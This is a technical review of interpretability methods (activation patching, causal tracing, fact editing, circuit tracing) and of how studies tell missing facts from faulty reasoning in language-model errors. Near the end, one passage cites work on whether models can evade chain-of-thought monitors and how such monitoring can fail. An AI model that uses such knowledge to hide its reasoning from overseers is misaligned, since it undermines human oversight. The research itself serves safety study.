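Activation patching is the usual way to intervene inside a network. The experimenter runs a model on two inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. If copying an activation from a run that ends in "Nuneaton" makes another run end in "Nuneaton" too, the answer depended on information in that activation.

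A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it has one list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token in the prompt. Attention heads update the hidden states by moving information from earlier tokens to later ones, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) update them by transforming the information at each token separately. The model predicts the next token from the final hidden state of the last token. In the prompt "George Eliot was born in the town of", attention heads therefore have to move information about Eliot from her name to the word "of".

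### Three runs of one prompt

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used activation patching to find where along this route a fact appears. Their version, called causal tracing, takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt and gives the right answer, and the experimenter records every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the numbers that represent the subject's tokens ("George Eliot") before the first layer. The model then usually gets the answer wrong.
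3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter overwrites one hidden state with its value from the clean run and lets the network continue.

The indirect effect of the hidden state at token *i* and layer *l* is the probability of the right answer *o* that this one restoration brings back:

$$\text{IE}(i,l) = P_{\text{restored}(i,l)}[o] - P_{\text{corrupted}}[o]$$

Suppose the probability of "Nuneaton" is 0.80 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.35 in the restored run. The indirect effect is 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30. The noise lowered the probability by 0.75, so restoring this hidden state recovers 40% of the loss. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer produces a map of indirect effects. These effects don't add up to the total loss, because each hidden state passes its contents to the next layer, and restoring the state in either layer can recover the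 same information.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the hidden state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of that effect came from MLPs, which recovered up to 6.6 points at this token, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers proposed that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about a subject once its name is complete, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) describes their method as a central framework for interpreting and editing models.

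The causal tracing map depends on how the experimenter corrupts the input. Meng and colleagues report similar results with different noise settings, but replacing the subject tests for different information than adding noise does. Noise on "George Eliot" can destroy nearly everything the name conveys, including that it belongs to a person. Replacing it with "Charlotte Brontë" removes only what distinguishes the two novelists, so restoring a hidden state that carries "English writer" would have no effect.

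The layer that tracing identifies also depends on the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with a prompt that began "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of". Two other wordings led to layers 12 and 20. The paper gives only a few such examples, but an engineer tracing a single wrong answer starts from a single wording, so the result may depend on it.

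### Where a fact is carried and where to edit it

Meng and colleagues tested their account with ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a new answer about a subject. In one test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. This seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the network stores facts.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested fact by fact whether causal tracing shows where to edit a model. If it does, edits should work best at the layers where a fact's tracing effect is strongest. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly, and measured each fact's tracing effect at each layer. They then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, trying nine different layers.

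They found that larger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, the usual choice for editing GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

These figures are less decisive than they look because ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation between facts for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more to explain, but tracing accounted for at most another 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most informative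 when the edit imitated it by forcing the model to give the right answer after noise was added to the name.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where hidden states carry a fact during a run, while editing shows where a change can alter the output. Each layer adds to what earlier layers produced, so an edit at one layer may override information from several others. An edit can therefore correct a wrong answer even when it changes a part of the network that didn't cause the error.

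Later studies haven't restored the link between tracing effects and editing success. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA. It was only 0.33 in Dream, because edits kept working in layers where the tracing effect had declined. The LLaDA result doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because it compares whole layers and their finding was about individual facts.

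The layer may also be too coarse a unit. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual neurons to edit and reports better results than methods that rely on causal tracing. But some of that improvement could come from a better way of editing rather than from finding the fact more accurately.

### Components with a backup

Causal tracing restores one part of a damaged run. Ablation inside a network does the reverse and removes one part of an intact run. The two can give opposite results when several components supply the same fact. Suppose components A and B both help to produce "Nuneaton":

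| How A and B combine | Restoring only A in a damaged run | Removing only A from an intact run |
|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | The answer comes back | The answer survives |
| The network needs both | The answer stays wrong | The network loses the answer |

If components A and B can each produce the wrong answer alone, ablating only A leaves the answer unchanged and makes A look irrelevant. The but-for test has the same problem when there are two sufficient causes. B may also do nothing until A is removed, a kind of self-repair that researchers call the hydra effect. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that a component played no part.

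Removing A and B together would reveal the backup, but the experimenter has to know which components to pair. A network with 1,000 components has 499,500 possible pairs, and a fact could have more than one backup.

### Tracing with a passage in the prompt

A retrieved passage is also a second source for a stored fact. Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, studied how the two interact in Atlas, a language model trained together with a retriever. They replaced the answer in a passage with a false one, copied hidden states from the run with the edited passage into the run with the original, and measured how far each copy shifted the output towards the false answer. This is mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a chosen intermediate part.

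Almost all of the effect passed through the tokens of the answer itself. Words for the subject and the relation mattered in a second experiment, which tested what makes Atlas treat a passage as relevant. Both kinds of word contributed about equally. These are some of the paper's examples for the question of what the capital of Sweden is:

| Passage | Atlas's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "In 1634, Milan became the official capital of Sweden." | Milan | 0.95 |
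| "Milan became well-known in Sweden since 1634." | Milan | 0.98 |
| "In 1634, Milan became the official capital of Italy." | Stockholm | 0.64 |
| "Milan has been the capital since 1634." | Stockholm | 0.51 |

Atlas was most confident when it copied "Milan" from the second passage, even though that passage doesn't mention a capital. A similarly crude relevance check could explain why a generator takes "Coventry" from a passage about Eliot's schooldays, since the passage names both Eliot and a town.

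In *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues ran causal tracing on two ordinary language models, Llama 2 and Phi-2, with and without a passage. They used 1,209 facts and passages that GPT-4 had written. Adding a passage reduced the indirect effect at the last token of the subject by a factor of about 10 in Llama 2 and about 35 in Phi-2. The researchers also blocked attention from the subject to the last token of the prompt. This lowered the probability of the answer by 20% in Llama 2 and 25% in Phi-2 when there was no passage, but by less than 5% when there was one.

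Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the models hardly use stored knowledge when they have a passage. But the same results could appear if the models used both the passage and stored knowledge. Suppose noise on Eliot's name lowers the probability of "Nuneaton" only from 0.90 to 0.86, because the passage still names the town. Restoring a hidden state can then raise the probability by only about 0.04, however active the stored fact was in the original run. The experiments therefore support only the weaker claim that the models didn't need the stored fact.

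### Switching between copying and recall

A more direct test is to push a model from one source to the other. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, tried this on three models with 1 to 2 billion weights. They wrote sentences that contained a false answer, either as a claim about the subject or in an unrelated remark. For Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, one sentence places the ridge in the Americas and another only mentions the Americas as a source of seeds. They averaged the hidden states for each kind of sentence and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that separates ignoring an answer in the text from copying it.

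They then added a multiple of this difference to the hidden states at the false answer. After a confident false claim, Gemma2-2B almost never gave the true answer without this change, but with it, the model did so for up to 66% of questions from one dataset. Subtracting a multiple of the difference made the model copy a false answer from a vague sentence up to 34% of the time. Both effects were much weaker in the smallest model, OLMo-2, at 25% and 15%.

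The paper's title describes copying as easier to induce than recall. Copying was easier in that it took an intervention one tenth as large and worked at more places in the prompt, but attempts to induce recall succeeded more often in Gemma and OLMo.

An engineer could use the same push as a repair test. If a model answers "Coventry" after reading a misleading passage, and a push towards recall changes the answer to "Nuneaton", the model had stored the fact and the passage overrode it. The result would need some caution, since restoring recall took a push thirty times the average difference and often made the models' text less fluent. A push that strong may produce behaviour that wouldn't otherwise occur.

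Other researchers measure the balance between passage use and stored knowledge without changing it. Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InterpDetect*, computed scores for both throughout a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and trained classifiers on those scores to detect unsupported answers. They attribute such errors to MLPs in later layers that add too much stored knowledge. *LUMINA* (2025) also treats an answer as less reliable if it relies heavily on stored knowledge and too little on the passages.

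A detector of this kind works only if the passages are good. Joren and colleagues found that models often answer correctly from memory when the passages lack the evidence, and it could flag those answers. It could also pass "the Sherbourne" as safe, because the passages on Coventry support it.

Tan and colleagues' classifiers also worked on answers from GPT-4.1-mini, although the scores came from Qwen. Qwen's activations can't show what happened inside GPT-4.1-mini, so the scores must partly reflect something in the text, such as how closely the answer matches the passages. The scores can help find wrong answers, including those from closed models, without showing what caused them.

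### A wrong answer has no clean run

Causal tracing copies activations from a run that produced the right answer. Hase and colleagues therefore traced only facts that GPT-J completed correctly, and Farahani and Johansson kept only questions that Atlas answered correctly both with and without a passage. When a model answers "Coventry" to a question about Eliot's birthplace, there is no correct run to copy activations from.

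In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) replaced the clean run with a noisy one. They added random noise to the subject of a question that the model got wrong and kept the noise that shifted the model towards the right answer.

They first sorted the errors by converting the MLP outputs at the subject's last token into a ranking of possible next tokens. If the right answer reached the top 1% in any layer, they concluded that the model had retrieved it but failed to select it later. Otherwise, they concluded that the model hadn't retrieved enough information about the subject.

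| Model | Too little information retrieved (% of errors) | Right answer retrieved but not selected (% of errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 30.2 | 69.8 |
| GPT-J 6B | 67.3 | 32.7 |

The patching results matched this division. Lower-layer MLPs had the largest effect on the first kind of error, and upper-layer attention on the second.

The ranking is a lenient test of what a model has retrieved. The top 1% of Llama 2's vocabulary is 320 tokens, which could include many English towns for a question about Eliot. A right answer outside the top 1% may still be stored in a form this method can't read, so the first column doesn't measure missing facts.

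The noisy run is also an imperfect substitute. In errors of the second kind, the subject was more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one. Noise might correct the answer by weakening Eliot's link with Coventry without strengthening her link with Nuneaton. Under the threshold Yu and colleagues state, a noisy run can qualify even if the wrong answer is still up to 2.7 times as probable as the right one. Their description is also inconsistent about which run receives the copied activations. Both problems may be slips in the write-up, but they make the patching results harder to interpret.

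A longer cue could provide a better clean run. If a model completes Eliot's biography with "Nuneaton" but answers a direct question with "Coventry", an experimenter could copy hidden states from the first run into the second. The copied states would have to come from early enough in the network, because a late hidden state at the last token may already contain the finished answer, in which case copying it would produce "Nuneaton" regardless of what caused the error.

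### Two-step questions that fail

Two-step questions are another way to avoid the problem, since a model may answer each step correctly on its own. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied questions such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" The model must first get from the song to John Lennon, then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. They selected questions for which a model gave both facts correctly when asked separately but answered the two-step question wrong.

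To see when each item appears, Biran and colleagues copied a hidden state into a second prompt and had the model describe what the state represents. Lennon typically became readable in the early layers, at the end of the phrase about the song, and Ono became readable later, at the end of the whole prompt. They suggest that models sometimes identify Lennon too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the fact needed for the second step. In Llama 3 8B, the middle item first appeared at layer 8.9 on average for questions the model got right and at layer 11.9 for those it got wrong. In two of the six models, however, the item appeared slightly earlier on the failed questions.

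They tested this explanation with back-patching, which copies a hidden state from a later layer to an earlier one at the same token and reruns the rest of the network, so that the information passes through some of the layers twice. Back-patching corrected the answers to 32–66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the token.

Those figures count a question as corrected if any pair of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs, so some of the successes may be luck. Copying back hidden states from unrelated prompts would show how many. Questions that models already got right also needed only one pair that left the answer correct, so the fact that 100% of them stayed right doesn't show that back-patching is usually harmless. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching isn't yet a practical way to correct answers, since nobody knows in advance which layers to choose.

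In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) divided the failures further. A model that can't name the river in Eliot's birthplace may still name it when asked about the birthplace of the film director Ken Loach, who was also born in Nuneaton, or it may fail from every starting point. The table shows how often the researchers could read the middle item and the final answer from the last token of the prompt.

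| | Question answered correctly (%) | Failed, but works from another start (%) | Fails from every start (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B: middle item | 67.8 | 59.8 | 17.7 |
| Llama 3 8B: final answer | 56.5 | 22.7 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B: middle item | 52.9 | 63.7 | 18.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B: final answer | 71.2 | 39.4 | 25.2 |

When the model failed from one start but succeeded from another, the results suggest that the second step failed, even though the model can evidently get from Nuneaton to the Anker. In these cases, the middle item usually reached the last token. When the model failed from every start, the middle item rarely reached the last token. Back-patching tended to work better on the first group of failures, while copying the middle item forward to the last token usually worked better on the second.

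These studies assume that a model works through the steps in order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion*, using questions with up to four steps. On four-step questions that Llama 3 8B got right, on average the final answer became readable at layer 4.2, before the first intermediate item did at layer 5.6. This reversal did not appear on two-step questions.

Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many possibly relevant items at once and later layers select among them. On this account, a model can fail because it recalls too little or selects badly, which resembles Yu and colleagues' division of single-fact errors. Another possible explanation for back-patching, then, is that it gives the early layers more to recall from. However, an answer readable at layer 4 may have no influence on the output. When the researchers damaged the early-layer activations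 at the end of the prompt, GPT-J's answers got considerably worse, but Llama 3's were affected much less.

The order is clearer in networks trained specifically for such questions. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) changed one intermediate item at a time and found that its models looked the items up layer by layer. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) used patching to show why some networks can't combine facts in ways they haven't seen in training. These networks don't treat an item they have produced as the same item when it is given as input. Adding training examples that map each item to itself helped. This explanation fits the failures Zhang and colleagues found in their eight-layer networks, where the upper layers couldn't look up a fact from an intermediate item.

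### Circuit tracing in Claude

Patching tests one location at a time, whereas Anthropic's circuit tracing tries to map the whole route to an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They replaced the model's MLPs with a trained substitute that has 30 million features. Each feature is active on few inputs and often has a recognisable meaning, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they calculated which features increase or reduce the activity of others and drew the result as a graph. The graph describes the substitute, so they checked it by suppressing or activating the same features in Claude itself.

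This method was used in the experiment where replacing Texas with California changed Claude's answer from Austin to Sacramento. The full paper also describes a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that operated alongside the two-step route, so even a correct answer can have more than one cause inside the network.

The method also works on wrong answers, because it doesn't need a clean run. Researchers used it to find that recognising a name switches off Claude's default of declining to answer. They tested this by asking Claude which sport Michael Batkin plays. Claude didn't recognise the name and declined to answer, but when they artificially activated its features for known people, it named an apparently random sport.

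A real error followed the same pattern. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he didn't write. The "known" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline to answer. This supports the explanation that Claude guessed instead of declining because it recognised Karpathy's name. But suppressing the features didn't produce the title of a paper he did write, so the experiment doesn't show whether Claude had stored one.

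Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. Activating the features for unknown names wasn't enough to make Claude decline the same question about Michael Jordan, and many of the effects required unusually strong interventions. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given. If most of a model's errors arise in attention, as Yu and colleagues found for Llama 2, a graph might show the wrong answer outscoring the others without explaining why the network attended to the wrong information.

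### From small models to large ones

Nearly all the patching experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion weights, and the largest model had 70 billion. Hase and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not apply to models larger than GPT-J. Farahani and colleagues suggest that the ability to switch between copying and recall may emerge as models grow.

Trends among small models can mislead, as research on two-step questions shows. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) found that larger models were better at recalling the middle item but no better at using it for the second step. In Greenblatt's later tests of immediate answers, newer models did far better than GPT-4, which suggests that the whole process has improved a great deal since then. Those tests measured only the answers, so they don't show whether the newer models' layers handle the two steps in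 the same way.

Current models also tend to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Causal tracing explains the choice of a single token, so in a chain of several thousand tokens, the experimenter first has to find the one where the error began.

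## Telling faulty reasoning from missing facts

A chain of thought is easier to read than a network's activations, so researchers often look for the error in the text. Suppose a model with no documents answers the Middlemarch question like this: "George Eliot wrote Middlemarch. She went to school in Coventry, so she was born there. The river that runs through Coventry is the Sherbourne." The first error is in the second sentence, which gives a false birthplace, suggesting that the model lacks that fact, and infers it from where Eliot went to school, suggesting bad reasoning. We can't tell from the text whether the model would have answered "Nuneaton" if asked directly where she was born.

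### Labelling written reasoning

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, collected 1,236 chains of thought from three early reasoning models, chosen because they were likely to contain errors. The labelling took four steps:

1. Software split each chain at its blank lines, and GPT-4 grouped the pieces into sections, about 16 per chain.
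2. Annotators with graduate degrees judged whether each section was correct and whether it helped to reach the right answer.
3. If a section contained an error, they recorded the first wrong step in it, explained the mistake and wrote a correction.
4. The researchers sorted the errors into 23 types in eight groups, including knowledge, logic and calculation.

In physics, chemistry and biology, knowledge errors and reasoning errors each made up 17.3% of the total. In maths, reasoning errors made up 25.3% and calculation errors 15.4%.

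The first wrong step in a chain doesn't always cause the wrong answer, because reasoning models often try an approach, check it and abandon it. Annotators judged 27% of the sections redundant and about a third of the models' checks useful, so some early mistakes probably had no effect on the answer. This is a good reason to mark errors in every section, as He and colleagues did.

Automatic judges were bad at finding the first error in a chain of reasoning. The best one, GPT-4 Turbo, found it in 57% of chains and DeepSeek-R1 found it in 30%, though both models are now old.

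Even a careful annotator can't separate missing facts from misused ones if the categories combine them. One type of knowledge error in He's scheme is the "incorrect recall or application" of a theorem. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (Barua, Eisape and colleagues, 2025) labels answers "conceptual" if they either lack a required fact or misuse it. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) lists incorrect claims about mathematical facts under logical reasoning, though another scheme would call them knowledge errors.

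One of Barua's results shows why the combined category is hard to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled a model's errors on competition maths problems written in Telugu. Conceptual errors made up 14% of the model's errors when it reasoned in English and 28% when it reasoned in Telugu. The model also got more problems wrong when it reasoned in Telugu, so by a rough calculation it made conceptual errors in 8% of its attempts in English and 23% in Telugu. Because the weights were the same both times, much of the difference probably comes from theorems that the model had stored but couldn't recall or use when it reasoned in Telugu.

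### The order of the checks

When an error fits two categories, the verdict may depend on which one the judge considers first. *LinAlg-Bench* (2026), a test of linear algebra, has explicit rules for this. A Gemini judge may label a response a hallucination for having fewer than two meaningful steps of working only after ruling out that the response broke off early. A one-step response that ends abruptly fits both descriptions, but it counts as truncated because the judge checks for that first. The rules also count miscopying a number from a matrix as a transcription error only if it happens before the first arithmetic operation.

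A judge would label the Coventry chain a knowledge error if it checked for false facts first, and a reasoning error if it checked for invalid conclusions first. If all of a model's errors were like this one, the reported share of knowledge errors could be 0% or 100%, depending on the order of the checks.

Allowing several labels only partly solves the problem. In *KLEAR*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 label 5,808 wrong answers that three Korean models gave to exam questions. GPT-5.4 could list several causes in order of importance, but the analysis uses only the first. For the roughly 15% of answers with more than one label, the ranking therefore determined which cause was counted. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) includes a "Hard to Analyze" category for ambiguous errors, which seems more honest than forcing a choice.

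There are few figures on how often two people agree on these labels. He and colleagues had annotators label some of the same material to calculate a consistency rate, but they don't report it. Barua and colleagues write that native speakers confirmed "high agreement" with Gemini's labels in four languages, with 20 answers checked in each, but they give no number. Kim and colleagues report agreement between two annotators (a kappa of about 0.6), but on how much knowledge and application each question requires, not on why a model got it wrong.

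### Supplying the facts

A more direct test is to put the needed facts in the prompt and ask again. If the answer is now right, the model presumably lacked a fact or couldn't recall it. If it is still wrong, the model presumably reasoned badly.

Kim and colleagues tried this on 702 questions that the Korean models got wrong. The table shows how often supplying the needed knowledge corrected the two most common types of error.

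| GPT-5.4's label for the error | K-EXAONE corrected (%) | Solar Open corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled a fact wrongly | 91.0 | 84.7 |
| Stated the right rule but misjudged when it applies | 75.9 | 78.9 |

Supplying the facts corrected more than three quarters of the errors in the second row, and for Solar Open the two rows differ by only six points. If the labels were accurate, the facts should have done little for the second-row errors, because the model had already stated the rule. Some of the answers might have been corrected on a second attempt even without the facts, and a rerun without them would show how many. The facts may also have helped with the reasoning, because supplying the relevant rule also shows the model which rule is relevant.

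The main experiment in *KLEAR* keeps the required knowledge the same but makes it harder to apply. Suppose a country protects bank deposits up to a limit at each institution. A simple question asks for the rule, and a harder one asks how to protect a very large deposit. To answer the harder one, the model has to notice that the limit applies and that spreading the money across institutions can protect more of it. In the hardest questions, the model has to decide which of two or more competing rules governs the case. The researchers generated 287 harder questions from existing exam questions and tested eight models.

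With three relevant facts in the prompt, every model except the weakest correctly answered at least 83% of the questions with one applicable rule. On questions with competing rules, scores ranged from 63% to 94%. Adding statements about how the rules relate raised the scores on competing rules by another 3 to 15 points. Kim and colleagues treat these statements as help with application. But a lawyer would probably call some of them facts, such as a statement that a certain exception overrides a general principle. The line between knowledge and reasoning therefore depends partly on what the experimenter chooses to write down as a fact.

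The labels shifted in this experiment too. On 30 sets of questions, each built around the same knowledge, GPT-5.4 attributed 42% of the Korean models' errors on the original questions to missing or wrong knowledge, but only 14% of their errors on the hardest versions. As a share of all responses, knowledge failures fell from roughly 30% to 10%, even though the required facts were the same. The original questions may have been unusual, since the researchers had mostly picked ones that at least two of the three models got wrong. A judge may also detect a missing fact less often when the reasoning around it is more complicated.

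*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) counts an error in a retrieval pipeline as a "composition failure" if the evidence for the final answer was in the context at some point. By this standard, 193 of GPT-4o's 214 errors and 188 of DeepSeek-R1's 210 were composition failures. But a model may need other facts too. If it received a page on the Anker and Nuneaton but nothing about where Eliot was born, its error would count as a composition failure even though it lacked a fact.

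### Asking each part alone

The compositionality gap is the share of questions for which a model answers each part correctly when asked separately but gets the combined question wrong. According to *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), Press and colleagues documented it in 2022 by asking GPT-3 models two-step questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts.

The gap is still wide in small models that answer directly. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 2 billion weights on 20 two-step questions. The models could supply nearly every separate fact, but each answered only 11 or 12 of the combined questions correctly. When they failed, they typically gave the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. The equivalent answer to the Middlemarch question would be "Nuneaton".

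"The Sherbourne" is harder to explain, because the model has gone on to a river but from the wrong town. Repeating the combined question with Eliot's birthplace in the prompt helps to narrow it down:

| Birthplace alone | Nuneaton's river alone | Combined question | Combined question, birthplace supplied | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coventry | The Anker | The Sherbourne | The Anker | The model lacks the birthplace or can't recall it |
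| Nuneaton | The Anker | The Sherbourne | The Anker | The model can recall the birthplace when asked, but not on the way to the river |
| Nuneaton | The Anker | The Sherbourne | The Sherbourne | The model doesn't use the birthplace even when it has it |

The compositionality gap includes both of the last two rows, although the second of these is arguably still a failure of recall. The test also needs a question about who wrote *Middlemarch*, because asking for Eliot's birthplace by name already reveals the author.

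Unreliable recall can also make a model seem unable to combine facts. Suppose a model recalls each of two facts 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, and always combines them correctly. It would answer both separate questions correctly 81% of the time and fail the combined question 19% of the time, so it would do both in about 15% of cases. That is close to the highest rate reported in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, 18%. In the same paper, models also answered some combined questions correctly without answering both parts correctly, so the separate questions don't always show how a model reached its answer.

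Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, reduce this problem with a second requirement. A model must answer each part correctly on its own, and it must also give each fact consistently across several wordings. This removed 15–44% of the cases that the usual test would have accepted. The simplest questions asked which of two events came first, always with more than 50 years between them:

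| Model | Facts given consistently (%) | Wrong order despite knowing both dates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.7 | 0 of 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.9 | 3 of 25 |
| DeepHermes-3 | 88.0 | 9 of 19 |

The samples are small, but DeepHermes-3 clearly did worse than Qwen3-8B, even though the two models had about the same knowledge of the facts. The models failed at least 80% of the time on questions that involved eight or more facts. The researchers reviewed 251 of these failures and found that 28% were scoring or formatting problems in answers whose reasoning was mostly right.

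Training experiments give better evidence that combining facts is a separate ability from recalling them. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions of this type, mainly rewarding correct final answers. Its failure rate on four-fact questions fell from 69.8% to 24.5%, while the share of facts it gave consistently barely changed. When they instead trained the same model to imitate worked solutions, the failure rate rose to 76.9%.

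These are small models, and they had to answer after at most four sentences of reasoning. When Qwen3-8B could reason at length, it corrected 23 of the 32 retested failures.

### Invented worlds

Stored facts can also hide poor reasoning. MuSiQue's questions were meant to be unanswerable without the accompanying text, but Llama 3.3 70B now scores over 26% without it, on a measure that gives credit for partly correct answers. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by testing models on a fictional world.

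They took about 161,000 connected facts from Wikidata, a public database, and generated two sets of over 6,000 documents each. One set uses the real names. The other has the same facts and sentences but renames everything consistently, so Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale, in the city of Metrovale. General knowledge still helps in the invented world (universities have students, for instance), but facts about particular people and places don't. The difference in performance is the knowledge advantage gap:

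$$\text{KA} = P_{\text{real}} - P_{\text{invented}}$$

Suppose a model without documents correctly answers 50% of the real questions and none of the invented ones. With documents, it correctly answers 80% of the real questions and 65% of the invented ones, so the gap falls from 50 points to 15. If the documents contained everything the model needed, the 35% of invented questions it still got wrong would be failures of reading or reasoning, because the model had no useful stored knowledge to draw on.

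Gu and colleagues found that giving models documents and better ways to use them reduced the gap but didn't close it. This suggests that models keep relying on stored facts even when they can look things up. Unfamiliar names may also widen the gap by being harder for the retriever and the model to process. Gu and colleagues point out that a low score in the invented world would be ambiguous on its own, because the questions might be too hard.

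Yu and colleagues also used invented facts, about kinship, positions and numbers, and put all of them in the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B answered all the separate questions correctly in only 36 of 165 cases. They report that it failed the combined question in 88.9% of those 36 cases, but their results for each type of question add up to 28 failures, or 78%. They conclude that the model has difficulty combining facts rather than looking them up. But in the other 129 cases, it got at least one separate question wrong even though the facts were in the prompt, so it also had trouble reading them.

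### Where long chains go wrong

A long chain has many places to fail. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, call each reasoning step a hop. The probability that a model gets every hop *r* and the final answer *y* right for a problem *x* is a product:

$$p(r_1,\dots,r_n,y \mid x) = p(r_1 \mid x)\,p(r_2 \mid x,r_1)\cdots p(y \mid x,r_1,\dots,r_n)$$

If each hop is right 99% of the time, a model gets through ten hops without an error 90% of the time and through 50 hops 61% of the time. Accuracy can therefore fall sharply as hops are added, even if no single hop gets harder.

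Li and colleagues tested four open models with up to 8 billion weights on seven tasks that can be made longer without requiring new skills, such as multiplication and counting objects. They sorted the mistakes in each task into roughly five to ten types and found that one or two types accounted for most of the errors. Those types became much more common as the problems got longer, while the rest changed little. In one task, the model had to track a state through a list of people's actions. With 50 actions, 78.6% of the errors came from recalling the wrong name.

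In that error, the model lost its place in a list, which isn't exactly faulty logic. No stored fact was missing either, because the names were in the prompt and the researchers had chosen them at random. A scheme with only "knowledge" and "reasoning" therefore has no good category for the most common error in this task, though an annotator might call it a knowledge error because the model recalled something incorrectly.

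Counting reasoning steps isn't enough to tell faulty reasoning from missing facts either. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) compared the number of steps, or hops, in models' reasoning chains with the number each question required. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote chains with the right number of hops that were only partly correct.

### Whether the written steps produced the answer

These labels all assume that the model reached its answer through the steps it wrote. Li's experiments offer some support for this. At the points where errors began, turning off a single attention head often restored the right token. When an ideal detector showed where to intervene, this correction raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 41.7% to 61.3%. Since correcting written steps improved the final answers, the answers must have depended on those steps at least some of the time.

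In other cases the text is misleading, as it was when Claude described carrying the one. An experimenter can test a particular chain by editing it, as with a retrieved passage. If the experimenter changes "Nuneaton" in the chain to "Whitby" and the model answers "the Esk", it used the written step. If it still answers "the Anker", it may have settled on the answer earlier, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it without saying so. Researchers disagree about how much such tests reveal in general. *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, a 2026 paper by Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, evaluates them.

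The usual reply is that a model has little choice but to write out its reasoning on hard problems. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of steps in a row before it produces the next token. A longer calculation has to pass through the text. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues defend a version of this view in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), which is about checking models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that such checks can fail even when a model has to write out its reasoning.

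Yu's results fit the reply. With short answers, Qwen3-8B's failure rate rose from 57% on four-fact questions to 92% on eight-fact questions. With long thinking, the rate stayed between 19% and 29%, so the extra text helped the model do something its layers alone couldn't. But part of the benefit could come from the extra computation rather than the content of the text, as it did when filler replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning.

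The argument is also much weaker for short factual questions. The Middlemarch question takes three facts, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of Greenblatt's two-step questions without writing anything first. A model could therefore reach "the Sherbourne" internally and then write a sentence about Coventry that leads to that answer. Making the model answer before it writes any reasoning can help test for this. If it already answers "the Sherbourne", the error probably did not begin with the false statement about Eliot's birth, even though that is the first wrong step in the written reasoning.

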